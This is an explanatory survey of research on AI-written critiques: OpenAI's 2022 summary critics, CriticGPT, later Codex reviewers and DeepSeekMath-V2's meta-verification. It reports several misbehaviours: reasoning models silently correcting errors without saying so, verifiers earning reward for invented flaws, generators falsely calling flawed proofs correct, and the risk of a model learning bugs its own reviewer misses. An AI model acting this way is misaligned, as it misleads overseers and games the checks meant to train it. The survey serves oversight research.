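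The help consisted of eight critiques from the model that had written the model summaries. The researchers sampled them at different settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is. They removed duplicates and sorted the rest by helpfulness score, which the raters could see. A rater could copy a critique into their own list with a click and then edit it.

Raters found flaws in 78% of the model's summaries when they had its critiques, compared with 54% when they didn't. Their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7 with the critiques. Overall, the critiques helped raters list about 50% more flaws without noticeably slowing them down. Most of the critiques pointed out omissions. The largest increase was in minor flaws, but raters also found more major and critical ones.

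Raters might list more flaws with help only because they accept whatever a model shows them. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used. The misleading summaries made it possible to check this, because their writers had recorded the flaw they intended. The writers later judged whether each rater had found that flaw and which of the rater's other critiques were valid. Raters found the intended flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without, each with a margin of about five points. The writers considered 71% of critiques valid with help and 73% without.

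In one of these summaries, about government bodies in Azerbaijan, the author falsely wrote that the Ministry of Internal Affairs prevents crimes by judges. The rater without model critiques listed two omissions but missed the false claim. The rater with model critiques used one that pointed out the false claim.

The critiques raised recall with almost no loss of precision. The average number of valid critiques per misleading summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. Calculated from the reported shares, the average number of invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39. Raters with help still missed more than half of the planted errors.

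Raters also found more flaws when they were shown more critiques. In an earlier trial, they found an average of 0.74 flaws unaided, 1.06 with four model critiques and 1.31 with eight. They took about six minutes in each case.

These results don't establish that critiques improve the labels used in RLHF, which usually come from comparisons between two answers. Saunders and colleagues first tried to test this directly, using groups of five raters as the standard of accuracy. Human-written critiques made a single rater significantly more accurate, but model-written critiques brought a small improvement that could have been noise. The team then moved on to the task of listing flaws.

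### Choosing one critique out of several

A model that samples several critiques of one answer will produce good and bad ones. In an answer about Mike Pompeo's view of human rights, the model wrote "principals" where it meant "principles". One critique gave the right spelling and received a helpfulness score of 0.73. Another recommended adding an "l" and received 0.13. A rater accepted the first and rejected the second.

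The score was worse at identifying which flaws mattered. An answer about Noël Oakeshott's family mentioned her four children. The critique that it should have named them scored 0.948. Another critique, that it omitted her father's opposition to her marriage, scored 0.834, although a rater rejected that critique. The training labels recorded only whether a critique was valid and helpful, not how serious the flaw was. The researchers suspect that the score favors nitpicking over severe flaws.

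The researchers then tested whether critiques led to better summaries. The model wrote a critique and a revision, and could keep the original if the critiqueability score favored it. With one sampled critique, the revisions were not clearly better than revisions written without a critique. When the model wrote several critiques and revised using the one with the highest helpfulness score, the revisions appeared better, though the results were noisy.

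*AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, an Alignment Forum assessment by a former collaborator of the team, calls the resulting win rate of about 60% over the original summaries suggestive but not decisive. In a randomly chosen case it quotes, the model's critique says that a summary of a 1997 cricket tournament should name the winner, and the revision adds that Sri Lanka won. The former collaborator considers this useful but not very satisfying, because it is unclear how much detail a summary should include.

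The comparison is also uneven because writing eight critiques takes more computation than writing one direct revision, and a developer could use the extra computation in other ways. When the model instead wrote eight new summaries and kept the one with the lowest critiqueability score, the results were about as good as those from selected critiques. Choosing the best of eight direct revisions may have worked even better. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from selection, which works without critiques.

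Small models gained little from either kind of revision and were especially bad at revising after a critique. In the Anthropic ablation, by contrast, critiques helped small models most. The results may differ because harmful advice can be spotted by reading the answer alone, whereas finding an omission requires comparing the answer with the passage.

### The gap between detecting a flaw and naming it

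Saunders and colleagues wanted to know whether critiques contain everything the model can detect. They compared three abilities, which they called G, D and C, for generating answers, discriminating good answers from bad ones, and critiquing them. To put all three on one scale, they measured how well each could choose between two of the model's own answers to the same question:

- G is the baseline, an ordinary answer with no selection.
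- For D, the model keeps the answer with the lower critiqueability score.
- For C, the model writes one critique of each answer. A rater decides whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the answer with the less damaging critique wins.

The measure is the win rate of the chosen answer against an ordinary one. Suppose the ordinary answer is a random pick from the same two. Half the time it is the very answer that the judge chose, which counts as a tie, worth 0.5. The other half of the time it is the other answer, and a perfect judge always wins. The highest possible win rate is therefore

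$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 = 0.75$.

With $N$ answers to choose from, the random pick matches the chosen one once in $N$ times, so the ceiling is $1 - 1/(2N)$.

An imperfect judge that picks the better of two answers with probability $q$ has a win rate of $0.25 + 0.5q$. Suppose $q$ is 0.8 when judging by the model's scores and 0.7 when judging by its critiques. The win rates are then 65% for D and 60% for C, compared with 50% for G. The GD gap is 15 points, the GC gap is 10, and the CD gap is 5. The CD gap estimates how much the model can detect but does not express in a critique that a person accepts.

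In the experiment, D and C both beat G whenever the models could do the task at all. On summarization, D also beat C, and this CD gap stayed roughly constant across five models of increasing capability. The larger models wrote better critiques but also got better at telling good answers from bad. The researchers concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they "cannot or do not articulate as critiques".

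The team also tried artificial tasks that a program could check. The CD gap was positive for 3-SAT, a puzzle about making a logical formula true, but negative for addition and for multiple-choice reading questions. The gap can be negative because the rater or the program checks the model's guess at a flaw, which raises C, while the critiqueability score receives no such correction. On summarization, C fell short of D even with this advantage, and still seemed to when raters saw eight critiques of each answer instead of one.

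Some of this may not be unexpressed knowledge. The researchers point out that the model may recognize a contractor's writing style and infer that this person's summaries tend to have flaws. It could then give a summary a high critiqueability score without detecting any flaw in it. The gap also depends on how the researchers ask for critiques, and a different prompt might draw out more of what the model detects.

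The gap matters for training because raters can only penalize the flaws they see. If the model can't explain why one answer is worse than another, raters who rely on its critiques may reward the worse one, and training will favor answers that merely look good. The researchers also describe a case in which critiques could do better than detection. If no one knows about a type of security vulnerability, a model can't learn to flag it from human labels. A critic might still point it out, and a programmer could then confirm it. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, later trained critics for code with reinforcement learning.

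### Later measurements

Most later studies measured only one of these gaps, and used different methods. The advantage of D over G proved unreliable. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that models were not consistently better at choosing among their own answers than at answering in the first place. *Mind the Gap* (2024) reports that small models, such as Llama-2 7B, gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Medium and large models did gain if they reasoned in words before giving a verdict, and with some checking methods the relative gain grew with pretraining compute.

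Writing a critique also remained harder than giving a score. According to *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025), models that explain their verdicts have often scored lower on benchmarks than reward models that only output a number. *Critique-RL* (2025) treats the two abilities as separate training goals. In its version for summaries, the critic first earns reward for quality scores close to a reward model's, and only later for critiques that lead to better revisions.

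*DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models reply to people in crisis, comes closer to the original question. It examined cases in which 22 models had failed to meet a criterion. Given the criterion, a model could nearly always tell text that met it from text that did not, and failures to do so accounted for only 4.1% of the lost credit. But when given its own account of what its reply lacked, a model wrote a new reply that met the criterion only 53.2% of the time. The models also often defended the omission. When they had left out practical resources for the person, they argued in 39.4% of their explanations that this was right. So models that seem unable to express a flaw may sometimes disagree that it is a flaw.

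Conversely, a model sometimes names the right flaw without being able to tell whether it is there. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026), 15 models judged pairs of medical notes, one with an error and one without. On one dataset, when a model declared both notes in a pair wrong, it pointed to the relevant sentence in both an average of 38% of the time, even though that sentence was correct in one of them. A rater who saw only the faulty note would have counted the critique as valid.

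Judging a finished critique seems easier than answering the question it addresses. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) compared eight models with the much stronger GPT-5.4. Measured against GPT-5.4's judgments, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, but its verdicts on critiques matched 95.3% of the time. Unless most of those critiques deserved the same verdict, a weak model could still be useful for filtering critiques, which is what the helpfulness score was used for in 2022.

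### Silent error correction in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they give a final answer, which in principle gives them room to mention any mistake they notice. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether they mention such mistakes. They planted an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, in a model's reasoning on a math problem and let the model continue. In one case, the error led the model to a result of \$20 in its reasoning, but it then gave the correct final answer of \$18 without mentioning a correction.

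Three DeepSeek-R1 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters silently corrected the error in 55% to 78% of cases on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and in 41% to 59% on harder problems. They corrected it openly in less than 6% of the GSM8K cases. Qwen3-4B more often corrected it openly (42.7% of the GSM8K cases) than silently (20.1%).

The models might have memorized the answers, or they might have ignored their reasoning and solved the problem again. The researchers wrote new problems to test for memorization, and the silent corrections persisted. The corrections also persisted when the researchers hid the original question or made the model begin its answer with a phrase that tied it to the reasoning above.

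The models rarely corrected their own mistakes silently. Without planted errors, wrong reasoning was followed by a right answer on at most 1.9% of all problems, including the many where the reasoning was sound. Among only the GSM8K problems with faulty reasoning, the rate was about 5% to 11%, still far below the rate for planted errors in the DeepSeek models. A likely reason is that a model would not normally make the planted slip, so it gets the sum right when it writes the answer, but it is more likely to repeat an error of its own. For self-critique, this means that tests with planted errors can make a model look much better at recovering from mistakes than it is with its own.

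Phan and colleagues also looked for the correction in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They averaged the activations from runs in which the model wrote a correct answer after corrupted reasoning, then subtracted the average for ordinary runs. Adding this difference as the model ran raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the planted GSM8K errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. Adding it also improved the detection of errors in written solutions by about 5%. So something in the model that affects error correction can be active without appearing in the text.

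Researchers disagree about how common silent correction is in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) says it is frequent in multi-step math problems, where a model may draw on memorized knowledge. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) searched for it and found only cases in which the model had probably seen the problem in training. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for many right answers that follow faulty steps. Most of the wrong steps it traced were never used to reach the final answer, so there was nothing to correct. An accurate critique of such a step may still miss what determined the answer.

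Other work has used linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, to look for signs of error that the model doesn't express. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used one to predict whether a model's solution to a math problem was wrong. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe gave a random wrong solution a higher error score than a random right one about 95% of the time. When asked, the model rated its confidence at 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. For four other models tested on new problems, the probe's figure was between 72% and 85%.

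Yuan and colleagues take this to mean that the model detects its errors and conceals them. However, the probe worked fairly well even after the first step of a solution, often before the text contained any error, so its early scores may partly reflect how hard the problem is. When the researchers compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem, the wrong ones still scored higher on average, but for one model the difference was slight.

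Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) found a further limit in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*. When they replaced an earlier result in a chain of calculations with a false one, a probe almost always detected the change but was nearly useless for predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. By contrast, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that activations predicted which errors a model could correct when its stated confidence did not.

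Even reliable error detection may not lead to a better answer. Yuan and colleagues had two small models revise their solutions. Accuracy fell by three percentage points when the models revised every solution, and rose by just one point when they revised only the wrong ones.

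## CriticGPT: training a code critic with planted bugs

The summarization critics of 2022 learned by imitating critiques that people had written, so their training did not reward better critiques over worse ones. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, added such a reward when they trained CriticGPT, a model that reviews computer code. They built it to help the contractors whose ratings trained ChatGPT, because a rater who misses a bug ends up rewarding the model for it. CriticGPT and the ChatGPT models in the study started from the same pretrained model, so having CriticGPT review ChatGPT's code comes close to self-critique.

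CriticGPT receives a question and an answer and returns comments, each attached to a passage quoted from the answer. In one example, the question asks for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution checks that the file's full path begins with those characters. CriticGPT quotes that line and warns that a file in a similarly named folder would pass the check. This is correct, since "/safedir_old/passwords.txt" begins the same way. But CriticGPT also criticizes the function for opening files only for reading, and ends by stating that all these issues "must be addressed". McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that it overstates the severity of the other issues.

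### From a planted bug to a reward

Almost all the code came from ChatGPT's training pipeline, and the researchers kept answers in which at least half the lines were Python. For most of the training data, a contractor edited the answer to add subtle bugs and explained each one as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractor could run an existing critic on the altered code and was supposed to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The team did not enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both the critics and the researchers to find.

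The same contractor then rated four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one consisting of the contractor's own bug descriptions. The contractor scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it pointed out the planted bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick or a fake problem, and how concise it was. Finally, the contractor judged how good each critique was compared with the others.

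The researchers trained a reward model to predict the answers to that last question, then used it to train CriticGPT with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The contractors' judgment, rather than a formula, determined how much an invented bug counted against a critique relative to a missed one. Their instructions told them to favor critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise, and that avoided nitpicks.

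### Why known bugs help

Critiques of ordinary code are hard for contractors to compare. Some claims may be obscure, and all the critiques may miss a serious problem. Many answers have no serious problem, so their critiques teach a critic little, and contractors may end up choosing between them on style. A planted bug gives the contractor at least one thing that a good critique must mention. OpenAI explained in its announcement, *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, that the person who planted the bug also compared the critiques and could therefore easily tell which ones had caught it.

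Raters also agreed with each other significantly more often when the code contained a planted bug and they had a description of it. On low-rated ChatGPT code, two contractors comparing the same pair of critiques often disagreed about which was better.

Of the individual questions, contractors agreed most about whether a critique included the planted bug, and clearly less about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. Planted bugs therefore make recall easier to judge but help much less with precision. The contractor knows which bug they planted, but not whether the critic's other complaints are real. DeepSeekMath-V2, a later system for mathematical proofs, has a trained check for flaws that the critic invents.

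McAleese and colleagues also trained critics using only comparisons of critiques of unaltered code. These critics did far worse on both natural and planted bugs. The researchers suspect that disagreement among the raters produced a worse reward model. Most of the team's data came from altered code, so the critics trained without it may also have had fewer examples to learn from. The team measured this only with automated evaluations, in which GPT-4 replaced the human raters.

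A drawback of this method is that people don't plant the same bugs that models write. The version of CriticGPT trained by reinforcement learning alone did relatively better on planted bugs than on natural ones, and it learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. A critic trained this way may find real problems but miss the kinds that the model writing the code produces most often.

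### Force Sampling Beam Search

Reinforcement learning made the critic's critiques short and more precise, but on natural bugs they could be less comprehensive than those of ordinary ChatGPT. To counter this, the researchers used Force Sampling Beam Search, a search procedure that makes the critic write longer critiques and uses the reward model to choose among them.

1. The program writes the characters that open a quotation, so the critic has to quote a passage of the answer and comment on it. The critic continues from there $n = 4$ times, which gives four critiques.
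2. The reward model scores the four, and the program keeps the best $k = 2$.
3. From each of these, the program removes the marker that ends the text, along with any closing paragraph that quotes nothing. It then opens a new quotation, which forces the critic to find something else to comment on, and samples four continuations of each.
4. The program repeats the selection and continuation until it has completed $d = 4$ rounds.

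The first round produces 4 critiques, and each of the other three produces $2 \times 4 = 8$. The total is

$n \times [k \times (d-1) + 1] = 4 \times [2 \times 3 + 1] = 28$.

The program then chooses among all 28, including the short ones from the first round. It picks the critique with the highest value of

$\text{reward score} + b \times \text{number of quoted passages}$,

where $b$ is a bonus that the researchers can set as they like. The following example uses invented scores. An answer has four real bugs, and the search has produced three critiques worth considering.

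| Critique | Quoted passages | Bugs missed | Bugs invented | Reward score | Total if $b = 0$ | Total if $b = 0.5$ | Total if $b = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 7.2 |

Without a bonus, the program picks A, which invents no bugs but misses half the real ones. It picks B once the bonus exceeds 0.3 and C once the bonus exceeds 0.6. Each switch catches one more real bug but also adds one more invented one. Every quoted passage earns the same bonus, whether the comment on it describes a security hole or a matter of taste, so only the reward score counts against padding.

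McAleese and colleagues tried four settings of the bonus, which produced critiques with an average of two, three, four and five quoted passages. Unless they say otherwise, "CriticGPT" means the setting with four. On natural bugs, the settings that produced more comprehensive critiques also produced more nitpicks and invented problems. The same search made ordinary ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but they never reached high precision, so the search could not replace the training.

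The method lets a developer move along this curve without retraining the critic. But the researchers did not know which point was best for training a model. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of human ratings for every setting and train a model on each, which they considered too expensive.

### How CriticGPT compared with human reviewers

The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. They still caught far fewer of the planted bugs than CriticGPT did, and fewer than ordinary ChatGPT with a suitable prompt. Contractors who compared the critiques preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

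McAleese and colleagues give three reasons why the human reviewers caught fewer bugs than the models. The most important is that the reviewers made fewer comments. This weakens the comparison a little, because a longer list of comments is more likely to include any particular bug. The reviewers also sometimes didn't know the software library, and some of the bugs were very hard to find. The researchers expect that some people could outperform the models.

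The results on natural bugs were closer. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one in 62.8% of comparisons, and to ordinary ChatGPT's in 62.7%. These bugs came from answers that a rater had marked down for a clear problem, so a person was able to find them. They were also less severe on average than the planted ones.

To estimate how much the critic training helped, the researchers trained critics of several sizes and compared them with ordinary ChatGPT models of the same sizes. Larger models missed fewer planted bugs. Extending this trend, they estimated that ordinary ChatGPT would need around 30 times as much pretraining compute to match CriticGPT used without its search. They call the extrapolation naive, and it applies to planted bugs, the kind CriticGPT was trained on.

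CriticGPT invented bugs and nitpicked less often than ordinary ChatGPT, but much more often than people did. Its invented bugs can be hard to recognize. In one printed review, of an encryption program written by a person, CriticGPT correctly identifies that the program discards the tag that would reveal tampering with the message. It also reports that the program imports its encryption library under the wrong name and risks a clash with an older, insecure library. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments is invented but don't say which. It is probably the one about the name, since the library does use that name by default. Both comments are worded with equal confidence, so a rater who doesn't know the library would have to look it up.

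In another condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own. These teams wrote much more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, though not more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. Their rate of invented bugs and nitpicks fell between the human rate and the model's. At the same level of comprehensiveness, the teams made fewer spurious claims than CriticGPT alone did at any search setting. Contractors preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided people in 60.4% of comparisons, about the same rate as for CriticGPT alone, so the editing mainly removed false claims.

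The researchers also returned to the 2022 question of whether a model can detect more flaws than it names. They trained separate classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. They tentatively concluded that such a classifier is a poor measure of what a model can detect, and they left the gap between detecting and naming flaws to future work.

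### Errors in data that raters had called flawless

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT, without the search, on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the contractor confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor rated only 6% of the "flawless" answers similarly low.

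The 6% is a share of "flawless" answers in general, while the 24% is a share of only those in which the critic named a problem. Suppose there are 10,000 "flawless" answers. Reviewing them all again would turn up about 600 poor ones. If the critic flagged 1,000, reviewers would find 240 poor ones with a tenth as many reviews. The comparison therefore shows that reviewers are more likely to find a problem in the answers the critic flags, but not what share of the poor answers the critic catches.

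The figures also combine two effects of the critic. It selected the answers, and its critiques may then have helped reviewers see real problems or persuaded them of doubtful ones. If 24% of the reviews confirmed a serious problem, the critiques in the rest had either named something minor or been wrong. Reviewing the answers whose critiques the reward model scored highest raised the chance of catching a problem and reduced the rate of invented ones.

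### From better critiques to a better model

CriticGPT was meant to improve ChatGPT's training, but McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on ratings made with its help. They assumed that if raters catch more bugs, the model trained on their ratings will write better code. They note that this could fail if the critic makes the same mistake every time, because reinforcement learning can exploit a consistent bias, whereas the mistakes of different raters partly cancel out over many ratings. For instance, if the critic always objects to a harmless way of handling errors, the model could learn to avoid that method.

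One experiment used a task closer to the ratings used in training. Contractors saw pairs of solutions to difficult programming-contest problems, one that had passed the official tests and one that had failed. They had 20 minutes to decide which was correct and could not run the code. Critiques from an early critic did not help them significantly. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues had likewise found only a small and uncertain benefit when raters used model-written critiques to compare two answers.

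McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic failed because it had too little computation. ChatGPT could rarely solve these problems, so the team sampled many attempts to find a correct one, whereas the critic had only one attempt at finding the error in each solution. They did not test whether a critic with more computation would have done better.

### OpenAI's later code reviewers

CriticGPT's methods influenced OpenAI's later work, but the company found it unsuitable for practical use because it was designed for simpler tasks. It reviewed a single short piece of code, whereas bugs in a large program often come from how one file depends on another. *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) presented GPT-5-Codex, a coding model with specific training in code review. The model reads the whole code base and runs the code and its tests to check whether a suspected bug is real. Experienced engineers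 found its comments less likely to be incorrect or unimportant.

In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025), GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms when it saw only the lines a programmer wanted to change. It caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could also read the rest of the code and run it. Special training improved the results further. CriticGPT's search had mostly traded missed problems against false alarms, but the new reviewer reduced both because it could check a suspicion before reporting it.

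The team still had to decide how sure the reviewer should be before it comments, and it gave up some recall to keep false alarms rare. Developers ignore a tool that often wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

$pS - V - (1-p)F$,

where $p$ is the probability that the comment is correct, $S$ is the cost that a correct comment avoids, $V$ is the cost of checking the comment and $F$ is the cost of a false alarm. Suppose a comment takes ten minutes to check and a false alarm costs another twenty. If a correct comment would save an hour, it is worth making when the reviewer is at least 37.5% sure. If it would save a quarter of an hour, the reviewer needs to be about 86% sure. A comment that saves only five minutes is never worth making, even if it is certainly correct. CriticGPT's bonus per quoted passage made no such distinction between serious and trivial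 problems.

The same team reverses these priorities for training. When OpenAI trains models to write code, its automated checks are meant to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise some false alarms. The checks can also use extra information about the task, so they don't have to guess what the developer wanted. Trębacz and colleagues advise against using one checker for both training and review, because a model trained hard to satisfy it could become overly cautious or adopt an artificial style. They therefore train the reviewer as a separate task.

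Instructions can also shift the balance between precision and recall. Trębacz, in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, said that GPT-5 lists a great many issues, but less precisely, if asked for every possible one, and lists fewer, more precisely, if asked only for serious bugs that the developer would surely fix. Developers can also use more specific instructions to tell the reviewer what matters in a particular project. In *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (2026), Srikanth gives the example of a programmer who renames an internal notification during a cleanup. The code still runs, but another service that listens for the old name stops receiving the notification. Developers can warn the reviewer about this with a written rule in the project's files.

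OpenAI tested such rules with known violations, much like planted bugs, and with harmless changes that resembled violations. With the rules, the reviewer found 98% of the violations, compared with 58.3% for the baseline. The harmless changes tested whether the reviewer avoids needless comments, which CriticGPT's planted bugs could not test. Srikanth gives no percentage for this, but writes that broad rules easily produced such comments, while a few narrow rules that also described the acceptable alternative worked better.

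Evidence from everyday use is plentiful but hard to interpret. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI. It commented on 36% of the changes that Codex had written entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people. These figures don't include the bugs that the reviewer missed, and an author may change the code to satisfy a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one. Trębacz recalled dismissing comments on her own code, then discovering after an hour of close study that the reviewer had been right. She also said that experienced engineers hired to grade the comments found it hard to judge code that wasn't theirs, a difficulty that planted bugs were meant to remove.

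Other published figures have the same limitation. OpenAI now offers a separate security review, according to its guide *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex*. In *Codex Security now in research preview*, the company reported that its security tool had found critical issues in under 0.1% of the code changes it scanned, and presented this as a sign that the tool spares reviewers needless work. A low alarm rate is compatible with high precision, but also with many missed vulnerabilities.

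The same model writes Codex's code and reviews it, so the reviewer may share the author's blind spots. Trębacz and colleagues also watch for signs that the model is learning to write bugs that its own reviews miss. So far they consider the reviewer similarly effective on human-written code and Codex's code. But when they tested it on problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, it found a larger share of the problems in human-written code. Its performance also fell faster on Codex's code when it had less computation. They suggest that the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to check, though shared blind spots would produce the same pattern. The test may understate such blind spots, because it left out any bugs that the earlier reviewer missed.

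Using different models as reviewers is one way around this. GitHub has rebuilt its Copilot reviewer so that several AI reviewers examine the same change independently and the system merges their comments. With a budget of three dollars, mixing different models raised the share of critical bugs caught from 61.3% to 66.2%, according to the Korean news article *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다* (송, 2026). This suggests that different models miss somewhat different bugs, but even the mixed group missed about a third of the critical ones.

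## DeepSeekMath-V2: checking whether the criticized errors exist

Raters could not use CriticGPT's planted bugs to tell whether the critic's other complaints were real. In November 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes mathematical proofs and criticizes them. DeepSeek trained it with a second check, called meta-verification, which tests whether the flaws named in a critique exist (Shao, Luo and colleagues, *DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025).

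Developers had mostly trained models for mathematics by rewarding correct final answers. This method can reward faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer, and it doesn't work for proofs that have no final answer to check. Models trained this way also tended to accept proofs with obvious logical flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore needed a judge that could assess the reasoning itself.

### How a verifier can earn full reward for an invented flaw

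DeepSeekMath-V2 trains a critic, called a verifier, that reads a problem and a proof, describes any flaws and then gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof should get 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or omitted details 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or severe gap 0. The verifier works without a reference solution. To train it, the researchers collected 17,503 problems from the website Art of Problem Solving and had a language model write and repeatedly refine proofs. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of them.

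If the experts' score is $s$ and the verifier predicts $s'$, the verifier earns

$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$.

An exact prediction earns 1, one that is off by half a point earns 0.5, and mistaking a worthless proof for a perfect one earns 0. The researchers multiplied this by a format reward, which is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise.

The content of the critique has no effect on this reward. Suppose the task is to prove that $n^3 - n$ is divisible by 6 for every whole number $n$, and the experts give a proof 0 because it only checks $n = 1$, 2 and 3. One critique gives the proof 0 for the same reason. Another gives it 0 for supposedly miscalculating $3^3 - 3$ as 24, which is in fact the correct value. Both critiques earn the full reward of 1. A verifier could learn to recognize weak proofs from superficial signs, such as their length, and make up a reason for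 the low score.

The loophole mainly affects flawed proofs. If the verifier invents a flaw in a correct proof and lowers the score, it loses reward because its score no longer matches the experts'.

### Scoring the critique as well as the verdict

To close the loophole, experts graded a set of the verifier's critiques, and the researchers trained a meta-verifier to predict those grades. The meta-verifier's prompt asks whether each flaw exists and whether the critique analyzes it accurately. A critique gets 0 if all its objections are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. If all of them are sound, it gets 1, or 0.5 if it contains inaccurate wording or a score that doesn't fit the flaws it found. The verifier's new reward is

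$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$,

where $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's grade. For the proof about $n^3 - n$, whose correct score is 0, critiques in the required format would earn the following rewards.

| Critique | Score it gives | $R_{\text{score}}$ | $R_{\text{meta}}$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the real gap | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names the real gap and an invented arithmetic error | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
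| Names only the invented error | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Names the real gap but scores it as a minor omission | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Finds no flaw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the meta-verifier gives full marks to a critique that missed the gap, as its prompt requires. If a critique reports no errors, the meta-verifier must accept its analysis "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof. The meta-verifier thus checks precision, while the score reward covers recall. That reward is 0 here because the verifier rated a worthless proof perfect.

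The score reward only partly encourages critiques to find every error. One fatal error justifies a score of 0, so a critique that identifies it but misses three others still gets full reward, even though a revision based on that critique may leave those three in place. Severity also has some weight because the score must fit the flaws. A critique that fails a proof over a trivial slip loses half its meta-verification grade.

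With the new reward, the average quality of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held out from training, while its accuracy in predicting scores stayed the same. This would be expected if the verifier could already recognize bad proofs but was not rewarded for giving the right reasons. However, the meta-verifier that measured this improvement also supplied the reward in training, so the verifier may partly have learned to satisfy the meta-verifier. The average may also include critiques that found no flaws, which easily get full marks. In that case, the critiques that did name flaws averaged below 0.85 before the new reward.

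### Making the generator assess its own proof

The researchers next trained a proof generator, using the verifier's score as the reward. They wanted the generator to improve its proofs over several rounds, which requires recognizing their flaws. But when they asked it to write a proof and assess it in a single response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. It could still repair a proof when given outside feedback on the problems.

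Shao and colleagues give no figures for this leniency and don't identify its cause. The generator started as a copy of the verifier, so it probably had some of the skill needed to check proofs, though later training on proof writing could have weakened it. The reward also depended only on the proof, so the generator lost no reward by falsely claiming success.

They therefore trained the generator to write a proof $Y$ followed by a self-critique $Z$, in which it gives its own proof a score $s'$. The verifier scores the proof as $s$ and also grades the self-critique, since the researchers had trained it for both tasks. The combined reward is

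$R = R_{\text{format}} \times (0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z)$,

where $R_Y = s$ and $R_Z = (1 - |s' - s|) \times R_{\text{meta}}(Z)$. If the format is right, the possible rewards include these:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Self-critique | From the proof | From the self-critique | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Names real flaws and gives 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0 | Names invented flaws and gives 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
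| 0 | Calls the proof perfect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Names real flaws and gives 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | Calls the proof perfect | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Calls the proof perfect | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1 |

A generator that has failed scores higher if it admits it, but it can't gain by failing on purpose. Even a half-right proof with a false claim of perfection scores higher than a worthless proof with an honest self-critique. The generator scores highest if it finds and fixes the flaws before it finishes. The prompt encourages this by giving the generator the scoring rules. It also includes the threat "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!"

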